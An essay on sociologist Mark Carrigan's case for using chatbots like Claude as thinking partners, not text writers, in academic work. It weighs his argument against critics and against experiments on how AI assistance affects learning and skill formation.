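# Mark Carrigan on using chatbots as partners for thinking, not as writers of text

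## Carrigan's argument and where it came from

Mark Carrigan is a digital sociologist at the University of Manchester, where he is Senior Lecturer in Education and Associate Dean for Digital Education in the Faculty of Humanities. Since 2023 he has argued that academics gain most from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by talking through ideas with them, and lose most when they have the chatbots write for them. He makes the case at length in *Generative AI for Academics*, which Sage published in December 2024.

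Carrigan trained in philosophy and sociology and took his doctorate at Warwick in 2014, according to his University of Manchester profile. He works in the tradition of the sociologist Margaret Archer. His early work was on reflexivity, which is deliberate thought about what one is doing, why, and under what conditions. *Personal Morphogenesis* (2012) describes people as fallibly weighing their circumstances against their concerns and then deciding what to do. He also worked on academics' use of social media, as Digital Engagement Fellow at *The Sociological Review* (CSaP, *Dr Mark Carrigan*) and in his book *Social Media for Academics*, now in its second edition. The *About Me* page on his website lists twelve books that he has written or edited. In *Lovely review of Generative AI for Academics* (January 2026), he wrote that his guides to social media and AI made the same point, that a change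 in technology gives scholars an occasion to think about how they work and more or less obliges them to.

### What the terms mean

Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images or other material on request. A large language model (LLM) is the kind that produces text. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error until the predictions fit the patterns in the writing. The trained model can then produce a fitting continuation of any text it is given, one piece at a time.

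A chatbot is an LLM set up to hold a conversation. Examples include ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and Claude, which is made by a rival company, Anthropic. The text a user types is called a prompt. Before each reply, the model normally processes the earlier prompts and replies as well as the newest prompt, so a user who explains a project at the start can get answers that take account of it much later. Carrigan often writes "conversational agent" instead of "chatbot". He argues that in scholarship it should be an "interlocutor", a partner in dialogue. The opposite practice is outsourcing, which means giving the chatbot a task, such as writing a passage, to avoid doing it oneself.

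### From warning to use

In March 2023, Carrigan was worried about the quantity of academic writing. ChatGPT was less than four months old when he published *Generative AI and the unceasing acceleration of academic writing* (2023) on the LSE Impact Blog, a London School of Economics site about research and its uses. Scholars were then arguing about authorship. At least four papers had credited ChatGPT as a co-author, and *Science* and Springer Nature had prohibited this. Carrigan thought it more important to ask why authors would want such help. Academics have had to publish or perish for generations, and a tool that automates part of the writing lets them publish more in the same time.

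The volume of academic publishing was already very large. Carrigan cited a 2015 estimate of around 2.5 million articles a year in some 34,550 journals, and a later study that put science and engineering alone above 2.5 million. In that study, growth rates over ten years ranged from below 1% in the United States and the United Kingdom to 7.81% in China and 10.73% in India. These figures predate ChatGPT and show that publishing was already expanding, partly, as he noted, because science was growing internationally. They don't measure what chatbots would add, so that part of the post is a forecast.

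Carrigan asked "Why do we publish?" and said that, in his experience, academics are oddly bad at answering. They publish because employers expect it, and where universities count publications, it is easy to mistake the count for the purpose. He feared extremely negative consequences if academics took up the new tools one by one, each under pressure. If they stopped to ask what they wanted the tools for, he thought they might spend less time on routine tasks and have a more creative working life.

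By August he was using LLMs himself. In *Superficial engagement with generative AI masks its potential contribution*, written for the same blog, he says he had once dismissed them as "autocomplete on steroids". He had reasons to want this to be true, since he was hostile to posthumanism (roughly, philosophy that plays down the difference between people and other beings or machines) and critical of the companies that own digital platforms. Then he began to experiment with ChatGPT 4 in his own work and found the improvement "genuinely shocking". His initial reluctance makes him a somewhat better witness than an enthusiast would be, but he was judging his own work and had nothing to compare it with.

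Carrigan had a mixed view of the technology at that time. He called ChatGPT and Claude "quasi-intelligent interlocutors" that did something analogous to thinking, with profound limits and patchy reliability. He did not believe they were or ever could be artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. The case for dialogue depends only on whether the replies help a scholar think.

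In the August post, Carrigan contrasts two ways academics use chatbots. Those who are "instrumental and instructional" use the chatbot to get rid of tasks they dislike. He predicted that their work would suffer, and that they would produce a mediocre version of what they would have done anyway, much more quickly. Those who are "reflexive and dialogical" develop their ideas in conversation with the chatbot, and have it review, synthesise, reframe and criticise. He predicted that their work would improve. He based both predictions on what he had seen in his own and colleagues' use, and offered no measurements for either.

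Carrigan was impatient with critical scholars who share a feeble reply from ChatGPT as if it settled the matter. He observed that their prompts were extremely brief, with no context, no description of the result they wanted, and no examples. He thought a prompt should be more like a blog post than a tweet, and that the user should expect to carry on from the first answer. He is surely right that one careless trial reveals little about what a system can do. But a careful prompt does not make the exchange a dialogue. Someone could spend an hour specifying an article in every detail and then have the chatbot write it, which would still be instruction. On Carrigan's account, the difference has to lie in the scholar's purpose, which in dialogue is to develop an idea rather than to be relieved of a job.

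Carrigan conceded that conversation with a human partner will always be more enjoyable and will usually be more productive, so a chatbot can supplement colleagues but is a poor replacement for them. He also advised academics not to use chatbots unless they would do so reflexively and accountably, partly because careless use increases the risk of hallucination, in which a chatbot produces fluent but false statements.

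### The book

Sage published Carrigan's *Generative AI for Academics* (2024) on 18 December 2024. He had described the plan for the book in November 2023, in a post also titled *Generative AI for Academics* (2023). The first three chapters cover universities, reflexivity and ethics, the next four cover areas of academic practice, and the eighth and last covers the future of academia.

The four areas are thinking, collaborating, communicating and engaging. In the chapter on thinking, the chatbot is a conversation partner with which scholars develop new ideas and projects, alone or together. In collaborating, it is something like a research assistant that helps coordinate a team. Communicating concerns the messages that academics can no longer keep up with. The November post proposes chatbots as a relief from this load, with a warning that relying on them too much would harm academic culture.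 Engaging means reaching the public now that social media have become volatile and polarised.

Only the chapter on thinking is about dialogue in the full sense. A chatbot can hardly relieve a burden of correspondence without doing some of the writing, and Carrigan sets standards of quality and etiquette for this rather than forbidding it. He has always left room for some delegation, but he fears that people will drift into delegating more than they intended. In *If we don't approach GAI with reflexivity then education is doomed* (2024), he found the ethos of the book in a passage by the attention researcher Gloria Mark. She describes how people who mean to hand over only a dull monthly report slide into handing over more, because they prefer what is easy. The aim, in a phrase from the published book, is to make the use of generative AI "routine without it becoming thoughtless".

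The final chapter returns to the worry of March 2023. In a review that Carrigan reproduced, the sociologist Tom Redshaw quotes the chapter's speculation about a "coming crisis of scholarly publishing", with spam books, spam articles and single studies split into several papers. Carrigan places his hope in the norms that academics develop among themselves, independently of university rules.

A year after publication he felt "a bit conflicted" about the book. In 2023 users had to word their requests with some care to get much out of a chatbot, and doing so gave them an occasion to think. By May 2026, in *The three structural trends shaping the AI crisis in higher education* (2026), Carrigan saw less room for reflexivity, because users no longer had to explain as much to chatbots and companies were building automation into every other piece of software. His newest book, *The AI Crisis in Higher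 Education*, which the university's library launched in autumn 2026 as a free resource, is about institutions more than individual scholars. Stephen Downes (2026), in a note on the book, identifies its central danger as lock-in, in which universities come to depend on AI and the providers then raise prices and restrict capacity.

### Scholarship as a process

Carrigan makes the argument behind his advice most clearly in *The urgent need to understand scholarship as a process*, a draft from the book that he posted in April 2024. It begins with the claim that ChatGPT 4 could produce almost any kind of written output with enough guidance. He wrote that a couple of offhand sentences got mediocre prose, but an expert who wrote prompts of several paragraphs and kept correcting the responses over a long conversation could get remarkably sophisticated writing within their field. His evidence is again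 his own experience, which he says was startling enough to make his earlier caution untenable. He credited much of the quality to the prompter's expertise, though he expected non-experts to need less of it over time.

If outputs are what matters, such as the essay a student submits or the article a researcher publishes, then people could not compete with machines. Even if their texts were better, they could not write as easily or as fast. Carrigan takes this reasoning to a bleak conclusion, in which human writing survives as a luxury for connoisseurs and everyone else lives among automated text. He suspected that something like this view was already behind universities' anxiety about student essays.

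Carrigan responds by denying that outputs are the point. He thinks the assumption that they are comes with an "instructional view" of the technology, in which a person gives a command, a largely passive system executes it, and the product replaces somebody's labour. He accepts this as a description of the basic mechanics. He also accepts that managers and funders may see things this way and replace costly people with software, as was already happening in scriptwriting and journalism. But he argues that individual scholars who adopt the view will miss the long, back-and-forth exchanges that these systems allow. His argument is limited to advice on how to work with a chatbot, and it does not protect people whose employers keep judging them by how many articles they publish.

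On the process view, an article is one part of a longer activity that also includes reading, fieldwork, presentations, conversations, note-taking and thought. Outputs still matter, but they are no longer the main focus. Carrigan takes the model from teaching, where many educators want to assess how a student has learned over time because a chatbot can easily produce an anonymous essay at the end of a course. The parallel is weaker for research, because a journal's readers see little except the finished article, whereas a teacher can follow a student's work as it develops. As a remedy, Carrigan proposes that scholars openly describe the part chatbots play in their work, in what he calls generative statements. He admits that institutions and networks will take a long time to settle how to do this.

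A chatbot enters this process as blogs and professional networks did before it. Carrigan has blogged for two decades, and in *Generative AI and the Anxieties of Academic Writing* (2025) he recalled the blog as a place to work ideas out in front of a slightly nebulous audience. Posts of this kind are provisional. The writer puts up a half-formed idea, sees what comes back, and thinks again. The draft makes the same claim for chatbots, and adds that articulating a new idea can help whether or not the response is any good. (Articulation is the act of putting a half-formed idea into words, which also changes and clarifies it.)

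The comparison with blogging explains well why a conversation might be useful even when the chatbot has no great insight to offer. It also shows that a chatbot conversation lacks people who reply with interests and knowledge of their own, and other readers who can see the exchange and join in. Carrigan himself notes that conversations with a chatbot are private, whereas blogging was public. A bad idea that a stranger would have corrected on a blog may therefore last longer in a chat.

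The last step in Carrigan's argument concerns motive. He draws on the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who observes that automation typically separates a task from the "motivations and intentions" around it. Carrigan argues that universities do something similar when they treat a publication as a countable unit and ignore the concerns that led someone to write it. He has struggled with a piece of writing and then realised that the topic did not interest him, whereas his writing flows when he feels curiosity or urgency. He is certain that others share this experience, and few academics would disagree, but he bases a large claim on it. He calls motivation and intention a "crucial epistemic resource", meaning that a scholar who cares about a question can get something intellectually meaningful out of a chatbot. This is plausible, since a person with a real question has grounds for rejecting a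 smooth but empty answer. However, caring about a question does not guarantee judging the answers well, and the draft gives no evidence that it does.

Carrigan added a point from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale in *AI is Here, But Is It Here to Help Us*, a February 2025 article for the website Social Science Space. Pasquale holds that a machine can't simply get the job done in most complex human services, because "task definition is a critical part of the job itself". Carrigan extends this to research. Before anyone can ask for a literature review, for example, someone has to decide which literature matters and what the review is for, and making those decisions is itself scholarly work. A chatbot can help a scholar make them more clearly, but he writes that only scholars can adequately define the work that scholarship involves. He also doubted that this way of working with chatbots would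 become mainstream.

Pasquale's point strengthens the case because someone has to decide what is worth writing, however well chatbots write. But it does not rule out a scholar defining a task carefully and then outsourcing the text. One passage of the April 2024 draft even seems to invite this. Carrigan separates ideas from the texts that express them, and welcomes generative AI because it radically cuts the time academics spend on writing, editing and formatting. Yet he also values articulation in the same draft, because finding words for an idea helps to develop it. The scholar might have used some of the time a chatbot saves to work out what to say.

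## Writing in dialogue and handing over the writing

Carrigan's fullest account of how he works with chatbots comes from *How to Enjoy Writing*, an unfinished book on what generative AI means for academic writing. He had drafted about 80% of it when he lost interest, and in April 2025 he released it as more than thirty blog posts. In the introductory post, *How to enjoy writing in spite of the lure of generative AI* (2025), he explains that he wouldn't have got round to this without Claude, which copy-edited and condensed extracts and chose some titles. Although he warns in the posts against letting a chatbot write for you, Claude also supplied a few bridging sentences, which he doesn't mark.

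### Pasting in a paragraph

The simplest method in the series is to paste a paragraph of one's own draft into the chatbot without any instructions. In *Prompting as a literary practice*, Carrigan calls this a "tacit invitation". The model gives a generic response to the substance of the passage, which Carrigan finds useful when he wants some reaction to his writing but can't yet say what kind. A scholar who knows what they need can ask for it, for instance three objections to the paragraph's argument.

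He tried it by giving two paragraphs about prompting to four models, all since replaced by newer ones. Claude 3.5 praised several of his points and ended by asking whether teachers of prompting should borrow from creative writing instead of computer science. The older Claude 3 was more cautious and warned that models like it may lack the sustained rigour of an expert reader. ChatGPT 4 restated the argument and suggested five aspects of it to develop. Google's Gemini gave a brief summary and listed four key elements, including "tacit invitation".

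Carrigan had little use for Gemini's list, but the phrase named something he had struggled to describe. Gemini had only turned his verb into a noun, since his paragraph, as published, includes the words "tacitly inviting the model to respond". The benefit is small but believable, because writers often don't notice that a passing phrase of theirs contains a concept. However, none of the replies he quotes disagrees with him, and one reply from each model is too few to show how the models differ in general.

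In *Four Ways to Use LLMs as a writing partner*, Carrigan compares conversations with chatbots to "rubber-ducking", a habit among software developers. A programmer explains a stubborn problem aloud to a rubber duck on top of the monitor, and often sees the answer while explaining. The duck contributes nothing, so the benefit must come from putting the problem into words. Unlike the duck, a chatbot can reply, and it can play a role the user assigns, such as a critical reviewer or an encouraging supervisor. But it can also offer an answer before the user has found one.

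Carrigan calls the purpose of all this "sense-making", a term he takes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. It means gradually clarifying a situation by framing it and putting it into words. He contrasts it with automation, the instrumental use he warned against in 2023. It will often save time too, but he thinks people who set out to save time bring assumptions that hinder sense-making. A rule from a list of advice he shared in *How to reduce your use of LLMs in a thoughtful and ethical way* (2026) makes this contrast easier to apply. Asking a chatbot what to do about a problem "outsources judgment", whereas presenting one's own analysis and asking what is missing only requests a review.

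### Asking for two sentences

Carrigan also shows what happens when a user asks a chatbot for text. In *Machine Writing and the Pleasure of Composition*, he started a new conversation with Claude 3.5 and, without giving any background, told it to write two sentences about the difficulties of academic writing. The sentences described scholars struggling to be precise while staying clear to readers outside their field. The grammar was faultless, but Carrigan objected that the description isn't true of academic writing in general, since much of it isn't written for such readers.

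He then repeated the request after giving Claude access to his drafts and notes for the book. The new sentences mentioned institutional pressures and the worry of falling short of a field's standards, but he judged them only slightly less generic. For the last attempt he kept the notes and wrote a much longer prompt. He explained that the sentences were for the opening chapter of a book on AI and academic writing, and should illustrate how well a model can match an author's intentions and how this might ease or complicate the work. He also asked Claude to show the full extent of its abilities. Claude's two sentences were now about his subject, the satisfaction that writers may lose when text arrives without a struggle, but they were vastly overcomplicated, which he blamed on his request to impress the reader.

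Carrigan says the detailed prompt improved Claude's results "immeasurably". Part of the improvement came from changing the question, since only the long prompt specified what the sentences should be about. He didn't try the long prompt without the notes, so the example can't show how much the prompt and the notes each contributed. It does show that background material doesn't specify what its owner wants to say at a given time.

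The post ends with the paradox that people have to write a good deal to get good prose from a tool that is supposed to spare them writing. In *Finding Joy in the Mud*, Carrigan goes further, arguing that if he were engaged enough to write a prompt that got more than a generic answer, he would be engaged enough to write the passage himself. In his experience, he gets stuck because he has nothing to say yet, and a chatbot can then only fill the space with text.

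Outsourcing can tempt even scholars who have something to say, because the writing a model needs from them may already exist in years of notes, posts and half-finished drafts. Carrigan's own hard cases are of this kind.

### Claude in Carrigan's voice

One of them comes from the same post, where Carrigan had begun a paragraph on the writing teacher Peter Elbow's remark that nobody can write a lot without finding some pleasure in it. He gave Claude what he had and asked it to finish the paragraph. Claude wrote that people could now be prolific while hating every moment of writing, and added a question about what then became of Elbow's insight. Carrigan thought this "perfectly captured" what he had been about to say. He wondered, without deciding, whether it was autocomplete extended from sentences to paragraphs or a kind of co-authorship.

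His verdict is hard to check because he had no version of his own to compare with Claude's. When a fluent paragraph follows from a writer's own premises, the writer can easily take it for what they were about to write. After reading Claude's paragraph, Carrigan could no longer find out what he would have written himself.

A hybrid text mixes a person's words with a chatbot's. A University of Virginia teaching page recommends an article by the academic integrity researcher Sarah Elaine Eaton, who expects such writing to become the norm. People edit and rework what the chatbot gives them, so nobody can easily separate the two contributions. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authorship Without Writing* that publishers won't accept an LLM as an author, but that there is no consensus about whether the person who used it is one. Carrigan draws no firm line. In *The Ethical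 Grey Areas of Machine Writing in Higher Education*, he says that most people would object to an academic signing a wholly machine-written text, but that this seldom happens because specialised work needs so much direction. He describes a range from skilful co-production to lazy outsourcing, and argues that detection software can't reliably find machine writing.

*The Eeriness of Writing With Claude* (2025) describes the case that troubled Carrigan most, although he had not outsourced any of the writing. In the summer of 2024, he gave Claude a messy 30,000-word draft and 10,000 words of blog posts, and asked it to state the book's argument in five propositions, in his own voice. The propositions were an outstanding summary, with his favourite words and the rhythm of his sentences. He found this eerie in the cultural critic Mark Fisher's sense that something which ought to be there is absent,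 in this case himself as author. He saw that Claude could finish the book with very little prompting, and he began to lose his motivation. The struggle to find words now seemed like something he could stop whenever he liked. The early stages of a project still felt safe, since Claude had needed his draft and posts to work from, but after some point finishing had become a technical exercise.

The request met Carrigan's own standards. He recommends having a chatbot describe a draft back to its author, and says that a summary of this book when it was half written was crucial to its development. This seems to have been the same summary. If so, one use of Claude both clarified the argument and took away much of his wish to write it, which a rule against outsourcing would not have prevented.

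### The tea ceremony

By 30 November 2024, Claude had about 60,000 words of drafts and notes for the book. In a post that day, *Writing has so much to give, so much to teach*, Carrigan describes fighting back the knowledge that Claude could finish the book by Christmas if he didn't insist on "a narrowly dialogical role". Later in the same conversation, he asked whether there was enough material for the two of them to complete an experimental book. Claude replied that there was, but that the impulse looked like an example of what the book warned against. Carrigan kept to dialogue. The advice was sensible but hardly independent, since Claude already had Carrigan's own arguments for restraint.

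The title of Carrigan's post *The Tea Ceremony of Writing* comes from the novelist Anne Lamott, who compares writing to a tea ceremony that people think they need for the caffeine, until they discover that they needed the ceremony itself. Carrigan connects this with a distinction from psychoanalysis between desire and drive. Desire, as he uses the word, is attachment to what the writing will bring, such as a finished book or recognition. Drive is the rhythmic pleasure of the process. He says everyone writes from a mixture of the two, but writing that depends mainly on desire is less enjoyable and harder to sustain. He likens LLMs to caffeine gum, which gives a stronger, immediate hit, so a person who wants only the hit has no reason to sit through the ceremony.

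Carrigan thinks the loss would affect the work as well as the writer's enjoyment. In *How LLMs change the relationship between thinking and writing*, he borrows Martin Heidegger's example of an apprentice cabinetmaker, who has to learn to respond to different kinds of wood, or else the craft becomes "empty busywork". Scholars have to learn to respond to ideas in the same way. In *LLMs can be used to help us go deeper into creative difficulty*, he quotes Elbow to explain why staying with a difficulty matters: better ideas come from noticing details that don't fit what one believed. A writer who lets a chatbot smooth over the difficult passage loses the chance to notice them. The prose and the voice may be exactly what the writer intended and still be lifeless. Carrigan allows that someone who has sat through the ceremony many times might skip it for a while without harm, but he expects them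 to be twitchy and impatient when they return.

This account explains well why an absorbed writer should be careful, but it covers less well the people who never found writing absorbing. Velcro City's *help us elaborate upon what we are trying to say*, a critical response from Good Friday 2025, observes that many academics find writing hard almost by definition, and that engineers in the blogger's old department saw it as an unpleasant obstacle to the real work. Difficulty in writing is also not always creative, since some of it comes from lack of sleep.

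Carrigan met that kind of difficulty with a co-authored article, which he describes in *We urgently need to talk about the temptations of LLMs for academics*. The deadline was close, he was exhausted, and the draft lacked a topic that he thought hugely important. He had notes on it on his blog, and he was confident that Claude could turn them into a section in his style, because he had already asked it to describe samples of his writing and used the descriptions to refine a prompt. He admits that this would have made the article better in the circumstances. He refused because he expected that if he did it once he would do it again, and he thought that the situations which seemed to justify it would multiply. He did have something to say here, so his claim that being stuck means having nothing to say can't explain every case.

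### Can prose be separated from thinking?

Inger Mewburn, who teaches academics to write and works at the Australian National University, would probably have used Claude. In July 2024 she argued on her blog, Thesis Whisperer, that a skilled user can get an LLM to write as well as most academics, if not better. She thinks people who get mediocre text from it are using it badly. She gives it context and precise grammatical instructions, and cites as evidence a post for an education research blog that Claude wrote in full. She estimates that this saves her around 12 hours a week, which she spends on reading, analysis and long lunches with colleagues. Delegating prose, she says, has given her more time to think, which Carrigan also wants for scholars.

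Like Carrigan, Mewburn is reporting her own experience, and much of what she delegates is writing that few scholars would miss, such as memos, references and ethics paperwork. She is more guarded about argument. She finds machine prose "thin" because it does little to anticipate and answer an expert reader's objections, and she suggests having the LLM play a hostile expert so that the author can supply the answers, which is close to Carrigan's dialogue. AI-assisted prose may also become monotonous across a field, even if each article is good on its own. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites growing evidence that such text leans towards particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns.

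Andrew Heiss, an academic who writes a good deal of statistical code, rejects LLM prose altogether. In *AI usage* (2026), a statement on his website last updated in July, he holds that writing is thinking, so text that nobody has thought through is meaningless. He calls it "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning words produced without concern for their truth. This is fair to text that someone pastes in unread, but less fair to a paragraph that an expert has specified, checked and corrected, because the expert cares whether it is true even if the model can't. Heiss does use LLMs for code, but he deliberately makes this inconvenient by keeping them out of his real projects, and he generally rewrites what they produce.

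Better models would make no difference to Mirjam Glessmer, who writes about oceanography and teaching. After reading Carrigan's book, she explains in *Currently reading “Generative AI for Academics” by Carrigan (2024)* that her words are too personal to delegate, even to a professional writer. She does not object to discussing a workshop plan with a chatbot, and concedes that it might be acceptable to have one put her own material into another format as a first draft. In a passage she quotes, Carrigan says he has let a chatbot draft slides for talks he has given many times, but not for new material, because that would mean "substituting the system's voice for my own".

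That habit suggests that the answer depends on whether the thinking is finished. The economist Johan Fourie (2026) develops this idea in *Writing Is Not Thinking* by dividing writing into several tasks, two of which matter most here. One is putting settled content into grammatical sentences, which an author can often delegate. The other is making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, which helps form the author's judgement. A historian who asks for a draft before stating the problem herself will usually get a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can edit it, but she is comparing revisions with a finished text when she should be building an account from the archive.

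Fourie also acknowledges the case for delegation. Suppose a scholar has 40 hours to spend on an argument, and each serious reformulation takes seven hours to draft and one to check. She can examine 40 ÷ (7 + 1) = 5 versions. If a chatbot cuts the drafting to one hour, she can examine 40 ÷ (1 + 1) = 20. Even if drafting took no time, she could examine only 40, because she would still have to judge each one. The gain should be largest for people who write in a second language. Fourie imagines a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of English that takes a native speaker one, and it is hard to see how the extra two hours improve her ideas.

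The strongest objection to this comes from the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who argued in 1985 that content and expression can't be separated. Authors work out the details of an argument by writing it down, and often discover that it is wrong. Fourie accepts that writing shapes content, and admits that his calculation works only where composing and judging interact weakly. They interact least in a settled description of a method and most in an original argument from uncertain evidence. He advises writing one's own account first, however roughly, and getting help with the language afterwards.

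Fourie acknowledges that no one has tested on scholars whether a generated first draft distorts their judgement, but he cites an experiment with 2,582 other writers in which a writing assistant favoured one side of a public question. Those who saw its suggestions ended up about 0.4 points closer to that side on a five-point scale, and most thought the suggestions balanced. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also describes how people who compose with AI suggestions stop retrieving ideas from memory and start evaluating and elaborating on what the system presents.

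It is therefore fairly easy to separate prose from thinking once the thinking is done, but hard before then. Carrigan says he knew what he wanted to include in his unwritten section but not how to include it. He still had to work out how the topic fitted the article, and Claude would have done that thinking for him.

### Whose ideas?

Carrigan returns to ownership in two posts from August 2026. *Don’t be a meat proxy for an LLM* discusses the term "meat proxy", which describes people who paste a chatbot's output into a conversation with colleagues. Willison (2026), in *Don't be a meat proxy*, credits the term to Niklas Gruhn and notes a similar use by Frank Allenby in March. Gruhn advises people to read, understand and check the output, then reply in their own words. Carrigan agrees. He admits to relaying chatbot text on his blog, because his exchanges with chatbots are often part of how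 he thinks, and says he will probably stop if he catches himself doing it.

Writing in one's own words doesn't settle where the ideas came from. In *The moral placidity of LLMs*, Carrigan gave Claude Opus 5 a post by Dominic Fox, who suggests that the mark of LLM prose is its underlying calm. Claude replied that Fox had conflated two things, and that such prose lacks the symptom, which is what human authors put into a text without meaning to. Carrigan recognised this as an intellectual contribution that didn't follow from his own reading or writing. In 2024 Claude had unsettled him by writing his ideas in his style, but now the ideas themselves could be Claude's. Until recently such contributions had come only occasionally, and he now thinks he has to take them seriously if he is to preserve his intellectual agency.

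He put the worry to Claude, and the answer partly reassured him. Claude distinguished an idea's origin from its ownership, which a scholar earns by testing the idea, placing it in context and rejecting parts of it. Academics do this all the time with remarks from supervisors and seminars. The argument is reasonable, although it came from the system whose influence was in question. But it proves more than Carrigan needs. If testing an idea and rejecting parts of it are enough to make it one's own, the same should be true of a paragraph, and Mewburn could claim the prose she directs and corrects. Carrigan would still have reasons to write his own prose, but they would concern what writing does for the writer rather than who owns the text.

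Carrigan concludes that scholars should treat such contributions in a "proto-citational manner", as something close to a source, but scholarly publishing has no system for this. He adds that as a conversation goes on, it becomes harder to tell whether the chatbot is a sounding board or a source, so the scholar may not know which remark to cite.

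## Whether other scholars can keep to dialogue

Carrigan learned to read, write and argue long before he could ask a chatbot for help. Milan Stürmer suggests that this may matter a great deal in his 2025 review essay on Carrigan's book, published in *Postdigital Science and Education*. Carrigan posted the essay's central passage on his blog in *A review essay on Generative AI for Academics*.

Stürmer argues that people may learn to think with a chatbot through the very reading and writing that chatbots threaten to displace. A scholar who trained before LLMs spread can probably tell "thinking with" a chatbot from using it as a "substitute for" thought. Someone who has never worked without one may find the difference much harder to see. If so, the practice Carrigan recommends requires a skill that people may not develop through it, though Stürmer leaves this question open.

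Stürmer also says that he shared Carrigan's enthusiasm in the abstract but couldn't get as much out of chatbots himself, because they didn't suit his routines and habits. He is a trained scholar, so the practice must require more than training. Carrigan's long habit of blogging was unusual preparation for thinking aloud to a machine. Stürmer wonders how far he should change his own habits to make room for chatbots, and suspects that academics without permanent posts may not get to choose. He is hardly a hostile critic, since he later co-wrote *The Platform Learns To Speak* with Carrigan.

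### Learning with a chatbot at hand

*Are academics making an (em) dash for AI?* (Times Higher Education, 2026), in which five scholars describe their own practice, includes an example of the displacement that worries Stürmer. Claude helped Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, write simulation code in hours instead of days or weeks. He would previously have set such a task for a PhD researcher or an advanced undergraduate, because wrestling with the mathematics builds physical intuition. When he does it with Claude instead, a student loses the chance to develop that intuition, which Moriarty already has.

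The blogger galsapir, in *cognitive offloading, exoskeletons, and remaining sentient*, describes something close to Carrigan's dialogue, in which Claude interviews the blogger, probing their thinking and challenging their conclusions. But galsapir feels fortunate not to have had these tools while under the pressure of university coursework, and suspects that only a minority of people will be this vigilant.

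An experiment with programmers gives firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as possible. A random half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen held a fellowship, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

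The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
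| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Took the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows, who asked for explanations, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The four people who began with questions and ended by delegating are the most relevant to Carrigan. He fears academics will make that shift over years, and these people made it within half an hour. The two highest scorers fit his account less well, because they had the AI write the code first and then worked to understand it. Two people are far too few to recommend that order, though.

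The results also complicate Stürmer's objection. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of programming experience, including seven years or more. Experience in a craft evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will learn a new part of it while a machine does the work. An established scholar who moves into an unfamiliar field may run almost as much risk of not learning it as a doctoral student.

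Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, study a task closer to scholarly writing and report a more encouraging result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any generative AI tool, and the other could use none. Both groups took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and the students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

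Students' essays improved only slightly while they had AI. But when everyone wrote a second essay without help a week later, the students who had used AI the first time wrote more clearly and kept more closely to the question. In the first session, they had spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. This supports Inger Mewburn's view that delegating some prose can free time for thought, at least when the thinking means learning what others already know.

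How students used the chatbot mattered here too. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mainly by having it explain concepts, and 32% as having it do the work. Students who used it for explanation kept their gains in test scores and tended to write better essays later, while those who had it draft their essays lost the improvement in quality once they had to write alone. The gains also tended to be larger among students with better grades, which gives Stürmer some support and suggests that a chatbot may help most when a student already has something to build on.

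None of this proves that explanation causes learning or that delegation prevents it. Both pairs of researchers assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies this weakness across a group of such experiments. The group includes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but worsened later work without AI, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The pattern recurs often enough to take seriously, but its cause is uncertain.

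Records of practice over several years raise the same problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that may indicate reliance on AI was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. Contestants must qualify by their own ability, so these contests may exclude people who let AI replace their practice. Two programmers with very different skills can also produce the same AI-assisted work. A journal editor comparing two equally polished articles has the same difficulty, but an examiner at a doctoral viva can at least ask the candidate to explain the argument.

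### Telling help from harm

To keep to dialogue, a scholar has to notice when it has stopped. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the failure to notice "cognitive surrender", in which someone adopts a chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or deliberation. They tested 1,372 people in three preregistered experiments using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer.

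*Cognitive Surrender*, by the software engineer Osmani (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers made half of the AI's answers wrong. Participants accepted the wrong answers 73% of the time, and their confidence still rose when AI was available. The figure measures how readily people trust an answer, but it is little guide to how often a chatbot would mislead them in ordinary use. Scholars should do better with a claim in their own field. However, a plausible reading of a difficult theorist is harder to check than a short puzzle, and there may be no agreed answer to check it against.

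Shaw does not conclude that using AI is irrational. Osmani quotes him as saying that the question is whether people know when AI helps them think and when it is "quietly doing the thinking for you". Carrigan's advice depends on people making almost the same judgement.

Carrigan took up the problem on 14 August 2026 in *What are the judgements which students are making as they use AI?*, which discusses a paper by Walton and colleagues. They had students walk through their use of AI on an assessment, and identified six kinds of "judgement events", moments at which a student evaluated the AI or its output. He was struck by two of their conclusions, that generative AI can help or hinder learning depending on the circumstances, and that students' own views of what they learned don't show which it did.

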